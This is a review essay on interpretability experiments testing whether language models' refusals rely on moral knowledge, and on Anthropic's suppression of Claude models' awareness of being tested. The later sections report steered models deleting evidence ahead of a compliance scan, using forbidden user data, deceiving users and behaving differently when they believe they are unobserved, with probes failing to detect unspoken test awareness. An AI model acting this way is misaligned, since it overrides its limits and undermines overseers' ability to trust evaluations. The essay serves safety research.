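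Some measurements cannot detect what they are looking for at any sample size. A low overlap between the refusal direction and the moral subspace might seem to show that refusal doesn't involve moral content. At the token just before the reply, though, OLMo-3's activations vary along few dimensions. The companion paper measures this with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the variances of the activations along their principal axes. If the activations varied equally along n axes and not at all along the rest, PR would be n. For OLMo-3, PR is 14.7, though the activations have 4,096 dimensions.

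Almost any direction in a space that narrow overlaps with a three-direction subspace. For random directions with the same variance pattern, the 95th percentile of overlap was 0.557, while directions known to be moral had overlaps of only 0.40 to 0.47. If the test can't distinguish moral directions from random ones, we can't tell from a low score for refusal whether refusal involves moral content.

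### The same swaps in Llama-3.1

In Llama-3.1, swaps at layer 16, the layer used in OLMo-3, changed the refusal signal erratically. The same swaps changed moral judgment consistently, so the procedure was working. The refusal signal was erratic because Llama-3.1 already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, which left the signal little room to change. An experiment on refusals therefore needs requests that the model refuses only some of the time, as well as ones it always refuses.

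Further tests suggested that Llama-3.1's decision was already fixed by layer 16, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurements in both models at layer 12. In Llama-3.1, the moral subspace accounted for 0.79 of the effect on judgment and 0.85 of the effect on refusal. The harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal, so refusal in Llama-3.1 seems to depend on moral content well beyond harm.

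The contrast with OLMo-3 is weaker at layer 12 than in the headline figures. At that layer, OLMo-3's shares were 0.53 for judgment and 0.43 for refusal, a gap of 0.10 rather than the 0.42 in the table above. The preprint gives no intervals for these four shares. It also notes that the researcher had some freedom in choosing the layer, since several layers before Llama-3.1's decision gave usable results. The main difference left at layer 12 is that the moral subspace carried about twice as much of the effect on refusal in Llama-3.1 as in OLMo-3.

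For Qwen2.5, the share for refusal was 0.54, more than the 0.38 carried by the model's harm direction. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether the refusal share was lower than the share for judgment. There was no interchange test of GPT-OSS.

### Intervening on refusal and watching judgment

The preprint also reports the reverse experiment, which ablates the refusal direction and measures moral judgment on 48 forced-choice questions. This ablation took a different form from the one in the first table, and it did reduce refusals.

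| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral questions answered correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 57.5%, 0% | 75.0%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100%, 0% | 87.5%, 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 90.0%, 47.5% | 75.0%, 60.4% |

In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, refusals disappeared while moral judgment stayed within the range that random ablations produced. A model can therefore stop refusing and still be able to judge right and wrong. General damage is a poor explanation for this, because a badly damaged model should also have done poorly on the moral questions. A double dissociation would also require a model that loses moral judgment and still refuses. Ablating the judgment direction couldn't provide one, because judgment never fell.

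In Llama-3.1, moral judgment accuracy also fell, by 14.6 points (95% interval 6 to 25). By comparison, random ablations of the same magnitude left it at 74.7% on average, and ablating the persona direction left it at 75%.

At half strength, accuracy had already dropped by 8.3 points (interval 2 to 17), although Llama-3.1 still refused 90% of harmful requests. This makes a sudden breakdown at full strength a less likely explanation. It also suggests that the model didn't lose judgment because it stopped refusing, since the loss of judgment came first. This second inference is weaker because the refusal rate can stay the same while the model moves closer to complying. If the internal refusal signal had already shifted, judgment and refusal could have weakened together.

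The dose-response pattern alone doesn't rule out general damage, since damage usually grows with the strength of an intervention, as it did for Tutek and colleagues. The random ablations are better evidence, because they left Llama-3.1's accuracy at 74% even at twice the magnitude of the full ablation. These controls match the magnitude of the intervention and not just the number of directions, which avoids one of the problems with random removal in BERT.

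Still, changes of the same size can do different amounts of damage, and the test did not measure general reasoning or instruction following, either of which could affect answers to forced-choice questions. An independent study makes general damage somewhat less likely. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that pushing models toward answering harmful requests severely worsened moral judgment in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly affected it in Qwen2.5-7B, while reasoning stayed largely stable.

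Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama-3.1's refusal direction contains moral content, so ablating that direction removes some of what the model needs for judgment. Refusing a request and calling an act wrong may instead both rely on a general signal of disapproval. Counting errors on right acts and wrong acts separately would help test this, because losing such a signal should mainly make the model call wrong acts right. On either explanation, the test shows that judgment depends on something in the refusal direction, but not that refusal depends on judgment.

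A manipulation check needs to test the model's own moral answers as well as use probes. After the ablation, Llama-3.1 answered fewer moral questions correctly, but newly trained probes still distinguished moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy. A researcher who relied on probes alone would have concluded that the ablation had left moral knowledge untouched.

### Small samples and different models

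Each of the 48 questions is worth about 2 percentage points. Llama-3.1's score dropped by four questions at half strength and seven at full strength. The intervals exclude zero, but they account only for the chance of drawing an unusual set of questions from the same source. A different style of moral question could give a different result.

The preprint and the companion paper have the same sole author and study one set of models. Reblitz-Richardson registered the main analyses in advance and published the later changes, so readers can see which conclusions had to be revised. One of them came from an early test that lacked a control. Pushing Llama-3.1's activations along the harm direction switched 23% of its replies between refusal and compliance, which seemed to show that the direction affected its decisions. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and added 20 random directions of the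 same length for comparison, the harm direction changed no replies, while the random directions changed 61% or 83% at the 95th percentile, depending on the strength of the push.

The ablation results in Llama-3.1 have a random control, so this particular failure doesn't undermine them. But the companion paper acknowledges that it can list only the errors someone noticed, so the agreement with Siu and colleagues is useful, although their study didn't test the interchange results or the effect of intervening on judgment.

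It is also unclear why judgment and refusal seem more closely connected in Llama-3.1 than in OLMo-3. The models have different training data, tokenizers and chat training, and they refuse at very different rates. Any of these might explain the difference. Comparing versions of one model that differ only in their safety training would be more informative. Until someone does that, a removal experiment on OLMo-3 is a poor guide to Llama-3.1, even if the removal works perfectly.

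## Components labeled moral that serve every kind of evaluation

An intervention can change a model's moral judgment without acting on anything specific to morality. A model that can tell that poisoning a dog is wrong can usually also tell that skipping a safety check is unwise and interrupting a speaker is rude. If the same parts of the model produce all three judgments, removing those parts takes away its ability to evaluate anything, including moral questions.

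A random-removal control can't detect this, because random components rarely contribute much to any of the three judgments. Detecting it requires a same-kind control, which measures how the removal affects judgments of the same form about something other than morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) applies this control to 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

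### Pairs that differ in one standard

Researchers often look for moral components by giving a model a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and finding which components shift its answer between "justified" and "wrong". Those components could be responding to the moral subject, the task of judging someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. One version of each pair is better than the other by a particular standard:

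| Standard | Better | Worse | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming | Hacking | the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |
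| None (descriptive) | steady rain | severe drought | The harvest after a season of ... |

Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers had in mind. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the raters largely agreed with them: 80 moral pairs, 107 about the other four norms and 40 descriptive ones. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the difference was a moral matter.

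The models saw each phrase followed by "is morally" and, in a separate prompt, by "is" alone. Both prompts began with two sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, which makes a word of praise or blame a likely continuation. The score S is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones. The model's preference for the better version is then

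G = S(better) − S(worse)

### Finding the "moral" heads

The researchers had already searched each model for attention heads that affect moral answers, using 73 other moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output on the better version, and recorded the change in S. In each model they selected the ten heads whose effects were most clearly larger on moral pairs than on descriptive pairs.

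Comparing moral prompt pairs with descriptive ones can make almost any attention head look moral. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. But the descriptive prompts also ended in different phrases, such as "is typically", and called for different answer words. The average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive pairs, but only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms, which had the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs. Most of the apparent difference was therefore not specific to morality.

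For the new pairs, Liga and colleagues therefore measured each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

share(h) = |e(h)| / Σ |e(h′)|

Here e(h) is the change in S from replacing the output of head h, and the sum runs over all heads in the model. If the ten selected heads were specific to morality, their combined share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms.

### The same heads judge theft and rudeness

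The share on moral pairs was about the same as the share on other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the first to the second was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07), and without the word it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful specificity. These figures pool all 14 models, and the evidence for any single model is weaker. With "morally" in the prompt, the interval fell entirely within that range for only 8 of the 14 models, although it did not lie entirely above the range for any of them.

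They then removed the ten heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The table shows the median loss in preference for the better version, as a share of the original preference. The last two tests use different scores from the first two, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| Test | Moral pairs | Other norms | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase followed by "is morally" | 23% | 28% | about 1% |
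| Phrase followed by "is", after the two opening sentences | 18% | 21% | about 1% |
| Phrase followed by "is", with nothing before it | 24% | 22% | 3% |
| Choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% | 5% to 7% |

The researchers also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment. Half described acceptable acts, such as teaching a dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten selected heads reduced the score difference between the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. In 10 to 13 of the 14 models, depending on the prompt, removing the selected heads reduced the difference more than removing any of the random sets.

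Removing these heads harmed judgments about tents, party guests and hedges about as much as judgments about cruelty, so the label "moral heads" fails the same-kind control. The ETHICS results alone would make a good case for the label, because the removal harmed moral judgment at least 12 times as much as a random removal of the same size.

General damage doesn't explain the results well either. When the models had to pick which of the two options contained a given word, removing the selected heads reduced the preference for the right answer by 6 to 7%, compared with 5 to 6% for random heads. The selected heads therefore seem to matter more for evaluating the options than for reading them. This evidence is limited, because only about half of the models did worse on the choice test after losing the selected heads than after losing any of the random sets. The researchers also did not test fluency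 or longer reasoning after the removal.

The heads also contribute to evaluations that don't involve judging conduct. Their share was about a fifth larger for the four other norms than for descriptive pairs about things, such as the harvest. To find out why, Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody does anything wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for the pairs about norms. The extra fifth therefore seems to depend on whether the phrase involves a person, not on whether it calls for judging someone's behavior.

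### Features that follow the word "morally"

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to label components as moral. These autoencoders approximate a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, called features. Liga and colleagues examined 14 sets of features from seven of the models and selected the features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones.

Most of these features responded to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on a descriptive phrase ending in "is morally" as on a moral phrase with the same ending. On moral phrases without the word, they were 1 to 33% as active as on moral phrases with it.

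Ablating such features would be a poor way to test what refusals depend on. A person who asks how to poison a neighbor's dog is unlikely to write "morally", so the features may be nearly inactive even before ablation. If the model still refused afterward, we would learn little about whether its refusals depended on moral knowledge.

### The part that is specific to morality

The models represent which standard applies. When they completed "... is a matter of", the most probable of the five standards matched the raters' choice 81 to 92% of the time. This information is widespread, since a classifier identified the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten selected heads and did equally well with that of ten random heads. A model that lost the selected heads would therefore probably still represent cruelty as a moral matter, even if it became worse at judging cruelty to be bad.

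To test whether judgments depend on this information, the researchers looked for the direction that carries it in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a Jacobian lens, a linear approximation of the later layers that estimates how an activation will affect the next word. Removing the direction for moral words, or replacing it with another standard's, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all.

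This intervention passes the same-kind control, but its effect would be hard to detect in refusals. Suppose refusals fell from 95% to 90%. By the same convention as before, an experiment would need about 150 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if no request changed from compliance to refusal. The drop could also be much smaller, because a weaker moral judgment might still trigger a refusal.

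An effect that looks specific to moral judgment can still come from the subject matter. In four Llama models, Liga and colleagues found neurons whose removal lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 9% and hardly affected the other pairs. They then tested most of the models' neuron lists on closely matched pairs, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. Under the raters' categories, the first would be a moral failing and the second merely imprudent. Removing the neurons weakened both judgments about equally, apart from a difference of one or two points in the two largest Llama models. The neurons seem to respond mainly to the danger, whoever is at risk. A same-kind control should therefore match the subject as well as the form of the judgment.

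### A morality vector tested on grammar and prices

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports a more selective intervention. The researchers studied whether models confuse moral goodness with correct grammar or a high price. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. To test grammar, they made four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. To test price, they added a background object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

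People's moral and grammatical ratings of the first set were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's grammatical ratings had a correlation of about 0.45 with people's moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77. Its price ratings also followed the morality of the act more closely than the retail price of the object. The largest closed models didn't show this confusion.

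To intervene on moral value, Cho and colleagues took the average difference in activations between 48 good acts and 48 bad ones as a direction d of length one, and changed each activation h as follows:

h′ = h − α(d·h)d

Setting α to 1 deletes the part of h along d. This did not reliably affect moral ratings, so the researchers set α to 2, which reverses that part. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, but its grammatical ratings moved closer to people's. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the layer where the intervention worked best.

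As a control, the model also rated the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of different kinds of weather. Reversing the morality vector did not consistently change these ratings. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the change in moral ratings, especially since a badly damaged model shouldn't get better at judging grammar and prices. The main gap is that the researchers did not reverse random directions for comparison.

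Calling this intervention an ablation is also misleading, because reversing the direction can send later layers a false signal that a good act is bad, rather than removing the moral signal. Some moral knowledge also remained, since a correlation of 0.68 is still substantial. If refusals collapsed under this intervention, the model might have been acting on the false signal, so the result would not show how it behaves without a moral signal.

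The improvement in grammar is compatible with the finding that moral and other judgments share the same heads, because the two tests involve different tasks. A model can count the grammatical errors in a sentence without knowing whether an act is good, so removing a misleading signal of goodness can help. In the pairs about tents and party guests, the model's only task is to judge which version is better. Grammar and price are also further from morality than prudence and etiquette are, so they make an easier control to pass. Cho and colleagues did not test whether their morality vector also affects judgments of rude remarks or risky shortcuts.

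### Ablations without a random control

Researchers can also compare different kinds of moral content with each other, as Reblitz-Richardson did in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, using OLMo-2 7B's directions for six kinds of moral concern, or moral foundations. Ablating the direction for one foundation harmed the model's continuations of prompts about that foundation more than continuations of prompts about the other five. Over 48 prompts, the difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14.

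Reblitz-Richardson calls these results preliminary and does not claim that they show the model uses the directions. The experiment had no random or other matched directions for comparison, so ablating any stable direction might have had a similar effect.

Comparing the foundations provides some control, because damage that affected all the prompts equally would leave no gap between foundations. But the directions may also carry information about subject matter. Ablating the direction for care, for example, might make the model worse at writing about illness or children even when the text involves no moral judgment. And because all six foundations are moral, comparing them can't show whether the directions also serve judgments of prudence or etiquette.

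### If the model loses evaluation and stops refusing

None of these three studies measured refusals. Liga and colleagues tested chat models without the chat format and read the models' judgments from next-word probabilities. It is therefore unknown whether removing the ten heads would make a model help someone poison a dog.

If removing the heads made the model refuse less, the random control would show that the heads mattered, and the model might still pass fluency tests. But its refusals might have depended only on a signal that something about the request was bad, rather than on moral knowledge. In that case, the model might also have become worse at noticing that a plan is reckless or an email is rude. This would fit the earlier suggestion that refusing and calling an act wrong both rely on a general signal of disapproval in Llama-3.1.

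Matching models on general competence might not solve this problem, because a model could keep its fluency, arithmetic and ability to follow formatting instructions while losing much of its ability to evaluate. Researchers would need to test judgments of prudence and etiquette separately, with enough questions to detect a loss as large as the one in moral judgment.

Moral judgment may simply be general evaluation applied to moral matters. Some psychologists hold this view of human moral judgment, and Liga and colleagues take no side on it. If it is also true of a model, removing the model's ability to evaluate does remove its moral judgment, and a collapse in refusals would still show that the model had been relying on some judgment that the requests were bad. But the collapse wouldn't show that the judgment was moral, since a model that refused to help poison the dog only because helping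 seemed imprudent would also stop refusing.

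## Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested

In a related experiment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suppressed awareness of being tested in models it was about to release and checked whether they still behaved well. Unlike a model whose value knowledge has been removed, a model in this experiment can still know what is right and wrong, and loses only a fact about its situation. If it then misbehaves more, and general disruption is not the cause, its good conduct probably depended partly on being observed.

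Suppose a driver always slows down near speed cameras. If we hide the cameras and he speeds, he may have been slowing down only to avoid a fine, or because the cameras reminded him of the speed limit. But if we hide them by fogging up his windshield, we will learn little about either explanation from how he drives.

### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, describes testing the model in 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers wanted to know whether unspoken awareness also affected its behavior.

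They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user.

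The researchers then inhibited one direction v at a time by changing every activation h as follows:

h′ = h − s·v

The strength s is the same at every token, so this subtracts a fixed amount along v whether or not the model represents the scenario as a test. Deleting the part of h along v would instead remove only what is there. A large enough s could falsely signal that the scenario is real, much as Cho and colleagues' reversal could signal that a good act was bad.

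### A small rise in misconduct

Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. With some of them, it also began to take misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9% of the scenarios. For most directions, the rate was 1 to 5% or zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

In one scenario, a compliance scan was about to uncover misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally, it refused to delete anything. When the researchers inhibited the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its original response had not mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

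General disruption could also produce such results, since random noise alone can make a model stop refusing. As a control, Anthropic inhibited ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced the model's talk of being tested less than inhibiting the chosen features did, and the model took no misaligned actions.

This is good evidence that not every push of that size causes misconduct, but ten features are a small sample. If a quarter of all random features could cause some misconduct, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The control was also matched in length only to the other features, not to the four directions from contrasting prompts, which varied in length and included the one that produced the file deletion. Even pushes of equal length can do unequal damage, as the random-removal controls in BERT showed.

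Another weakness is that Anthropic's researchers adjusted the strength informally to get the largest observable effects without seriously degrading the model. If those effects included misaligned actions, the results may favor the chosen directions over the random ones. Tutek and colleagues, by contrast, chose their unlearning settings without regard to how many answers changed.

### Coherent misconduct

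To check for damage, Anthropic used a classifier to find and exclude garbled transcripts. This keeps gibberish from counting as misconduct, but a model can write clearly and still reason worse than before. In the file-deletion case, the steered model didn't reason aloud about whether to delete the files, as Claude usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have degraded its reasoning. The researchers call for more systematic ways to measure degradation.

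Another transcript is harder to explain by lost comprehension, because Claude understood the rule it broke. The transcript comes from an automated audit, in which a second model creates a scenario, plays it out with Claude and scores how concerning Claude's behavior is. Claude had to train a content-moderation model and had access to user data marked "do not use". Without steering, it left the data out. With the feature for fake or suspicious content inhibited, it wrote that using the data would violate the stated policy, then used it anyway to improve performance. This is only one transcript, and responses to the same scenario can vary by chance.

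In 50 audit scenarios, the researchers used weaker steering because the longer conversations were easier to disrupt. The strongest effects on the concern scores were significantly larger than those of random features at the same strength. The model mainly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

The results also depended on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally mentioned testing on all 50 prompts that offered a chance to sabotage research. Inhibiting its awareness of testing raised misaligned actions from zero to only one or a few of the 50. On a test about financial crimes, where it had mentioned testing 10% of the time, misaligned actions stayed at zero. If awareness of testing were the main reason for its good behavior, inhibition should have had a large effect on the research test. But inhibition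 reduced talk of testing without always eliminating it, so some awareness may have remained.

In an earlier training snapshot of the model, almost every direction reduced talk of testing to zero, and misaligned actions rose more than in the final model. The model's behavior may have come to depend less on awareness of being tested as training continued, or the earlier snapshot may have been easier to disrupt.

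Anthropic also looked for evidence without steering the model, by sampling ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four awareness-related features predicted whether the model would behave well, but accounted for little of the variation in behavior. Steering damage can't explain this result, but it is only a correlation.

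### Random features matter in Claude Opus 4.5

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a better-controlled version of the experiment. Anthropic fixed the strength at a quarter of the average activation length, roughly the most it could use while keeping garbled or otherwise strange output negligible. Adding a perpendicular vector of this size turns an average-length activation by about 14 degrees.

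Anthropic again used random features as a baseline, and this time the random features also increased misconduct in the audits. The table compares the two models on the tests for which it describes the effect of random features.

| Model and test | Awareness inhibited | Random features inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, invented scenarios | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Stayed at 0% |
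| Sonnet 4.5, audits | Concerning behavior rose with several directions | Smaller effects than the strongest directions |
| Opus 4.5, audits | Misaligned behavior rose modestly | Rose less |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Rose slightly with some directions | No rise |
| Opus 4.5, deception and sycophancy | Worse with several directions, better with some | Sometimes changed as much |

Anthropic concludes that some of the increase in the audits, though probably not all, came from pushing the model outside its normal range. Comparing only with the unsteered model would have made the whole increase look like an effect of lost awareness.

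In the deception test, a developer instructed Claude to mislead a user in a way that would probably harm the user. The sycophancy test measured how firmly Claude disagreed with users who were convinced of impossible things. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever mentioned testing in either test, and random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen directions did. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that awareness had supported its honesty. Inhibiting awareness did not change the results of two further tests, on research sabotage and on framing someone for a crime.

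The Opus 4.5 experiments also included multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols and molecular cloning. Inhibiting awareness had no significant effect on the scores. Anthropic ran this test to find out whether the model was hiding its abilities, but it is also a limited check on competence. The result suggests that severe damage is less likely, but like MMLU, the test could miss a loss of ability in longer written tasks, such as the audits.

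### Awareness of tests and awareness of misuse

The experiment appears again in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). According to the conclusion quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts in the audits, and had limited effects on other tests.

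Anthropic offers two explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with harmful misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Or the model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it might also consider this with real users. Under the second explanation, the model would have lost some of its ability to recognize misuse.

The feature for fake or suspicious content raises the same doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model could use it to notice a staged test or a fraudulent invoice. Liga and colleagues' results on supposedly moral heads show that a component's label can easily be narrower than its function. Asking the steered model to identify scams in ordinary emails would help show whether it had become less suspicious in general.

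The directions might also combine awareness of testing with ethical content. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behavior and the chosen features don't appear to encode ethics.

Even if the directions represent only awareness of testing, this awareness can improve behavior in more than one way. The model might behave well because it expects someone to judge it or, as Anthropic suggests, because the signs of a test remind it of its principles. Its behavior would depend on the situation in both cases, but only in the first would the model resemble the driver who fears a fine.

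A model that cares about consequences has less reason to behave well when it believes the scenario is fictional, because deleting imaginary files harms nobody. If its behavior gets worse when it loses that belief, and disruption isn't the cause, concern about consequences can't fully explain its original behavior.

The question has become more pressing as references to testing have become more common in text generated by Claude models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports many more such references than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in text from Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, than from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges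 that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

### Checking that the awareness has gone

These experiments mostly judge whether the inhibition worked by checking whether the model stops mentioning tests. This is evidence that it worked, but the model may still recognize tests without mentioning them. Mowshowitz reads the Opus 4.6 results this way, with some qualification, writing that steering reduced spoken awareness without much effect on unspoken awareness.

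*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute showing that a model can recognize tests much more often than it mentions them. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

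To study awareness of being tested that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § in an answer whenever it believes it is being tested. They did this by fine-tuning it on invented documents about a family of models that behave this way. They then trained it to keep writing the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

The symbol generally followed what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and 94.3% when the prompt said the model was being evaluated. But in scenarios where the model acted as an agent and could misbehave, it appeared in 0.2% normally and 0.4% with the same statement. The symbol is therefore a poor indicator of awareness in the kind of test where Anthropic found misaligned actions.

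Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None consistently did better than chance. The researchers had fitted all these tools to the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the fine-tuned model represents tests. Still, a probe's failure to detect awareness after steering is weak evidence that the awareness is gone.

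At least 91% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to the invented scenarios contained no misaligned action, whichever direction the researchers inhibited. However, the model may have kept enough awareness of being tested to support its good conduct.

### Independent studies disagree

Independent experiments have produced mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering test awareness changed safety-related behavior in different directions in different models. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about testing in their written reasoning. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Steering can push activations outside their usual range more directly than editing the reasoning can, but editing tests only awareness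 that the model has put into words.

Hua and colleagues avoided some of the uncertainty by training a model whose behavior was known to depend on the situation. It added type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program uses, to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering it to act as if deployed reduced the type hints, which shows that steering can reveal a dependence on being tested when one exists. Claude's good conduct is harder to assess because nobody knows in advance how much of it depends on being tested.

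## Designing a capability-matched test

No experiment so far compares a model that has lost its moral knowledge with an equally damaged model that still has it. The table lists what each study altered, what got worse, and which explanation its controls do not rule out.

| Study | Target of the intervention | What fell | Main controls | Explanation still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | Grammatical properties in BERT | Word prediction | Random directions; labels returned | Unequal damage from targeted and random removal |
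| Tutek and colleagues | One step of written reasoning | Stability of the answer | Other questions to the same model | Damage to nearby knowledge |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Biology | Prediction of other subjects | Equal forgetting | Other effects of the masked training |
| Shahani and Scheutz | Nothing specific (random noise) | Refusals | Readable replies only | General damage, including lost recognition |
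| Mushtaq and colleagues | Refusals in one domain | Refusals in other domains | MMLU; fine-tuning for comparison | A learned habit of not refusing |
| Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-2 | Six moral foundations | Text about the same foundation | The other five foundations | The effect of ablating any stable direction |
| *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, OLMo-3 | Moral judgment | Nothing; refusals rose | Random directions; a persona direction | Undecided, because judgment survived |
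| The same preprint, Llama-3.1 | Refusal | Refusals and moral judgment | Random ablations of equal magnitude | Shared moral content, shared disapproval or damage |
| Liga and colleagues | Ten "moral" attention heads | Moral and other judgments | Random heads; judgments by other norms | Lost ability to evaluate anything |
| Anthropic | Awareness of being tested | Good conduct, slightly | Random features | Disruption or lost recognition of misuse |

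A capability-matched test combines ideas from several of these studies. Elazar and colleagues gave the missing information back, Wybitul and colleagues compared models at equal forgetting, and Liga and colleagues tested judgments of the same kind. To run the test, researchers remove moral knowledge from one copy of a model, damage other copies in other ways until they are as incompetent as the first, and compare how often the copies refuse harmful requests.

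### Confirming that the knowledge is gone

Researchers should choose the removal method before they count any refusals, and judge it on both forgetting and general competence. *Cascade* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods score well on individual measures of forgetting but make the model much less useful, while others keep it useful but leave much of the knowledge recoverable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sorts methods into those that do almost nothing, those whose effects are partly localized, and those that mainly cause collateral damage; only the partly localized methods are worth using for this test.

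A model can also fail every question about a subject and still have the knowledge. One way to find out is to retrain it briefly and see how fast the knowledge returns. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did this with the fictional authors from TOFU. They measured the remaining knowledge by extraction strength:

ES = 1 − k/n

Here n is the length of an answer in tokens, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest correctly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, ES is 0.75.

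After unlearning with RMU, a small Llama model had an ES of 0.035, lower than the 0.060 of a reference model trained without the forgotten authors. One pass of training on the forgotten and retained facts raised the unlearned model's ES to 0.461, but raised the reference model's to only 0.068. RMU had evidently left much of the knowledge in place.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers retrained the model. At half the learning rate, ES rose only to 0.047. At ten times the rate, it reached only 0.134, because the training damaged the model. With a simpler optimizer, it didn't rise at all. Relearning may therefore fail just because the training was ineffective, so researchers should try the same training on a model known to be hiding the knowledge. They also need the reference model, because ten passes raised even its score to 0.365.

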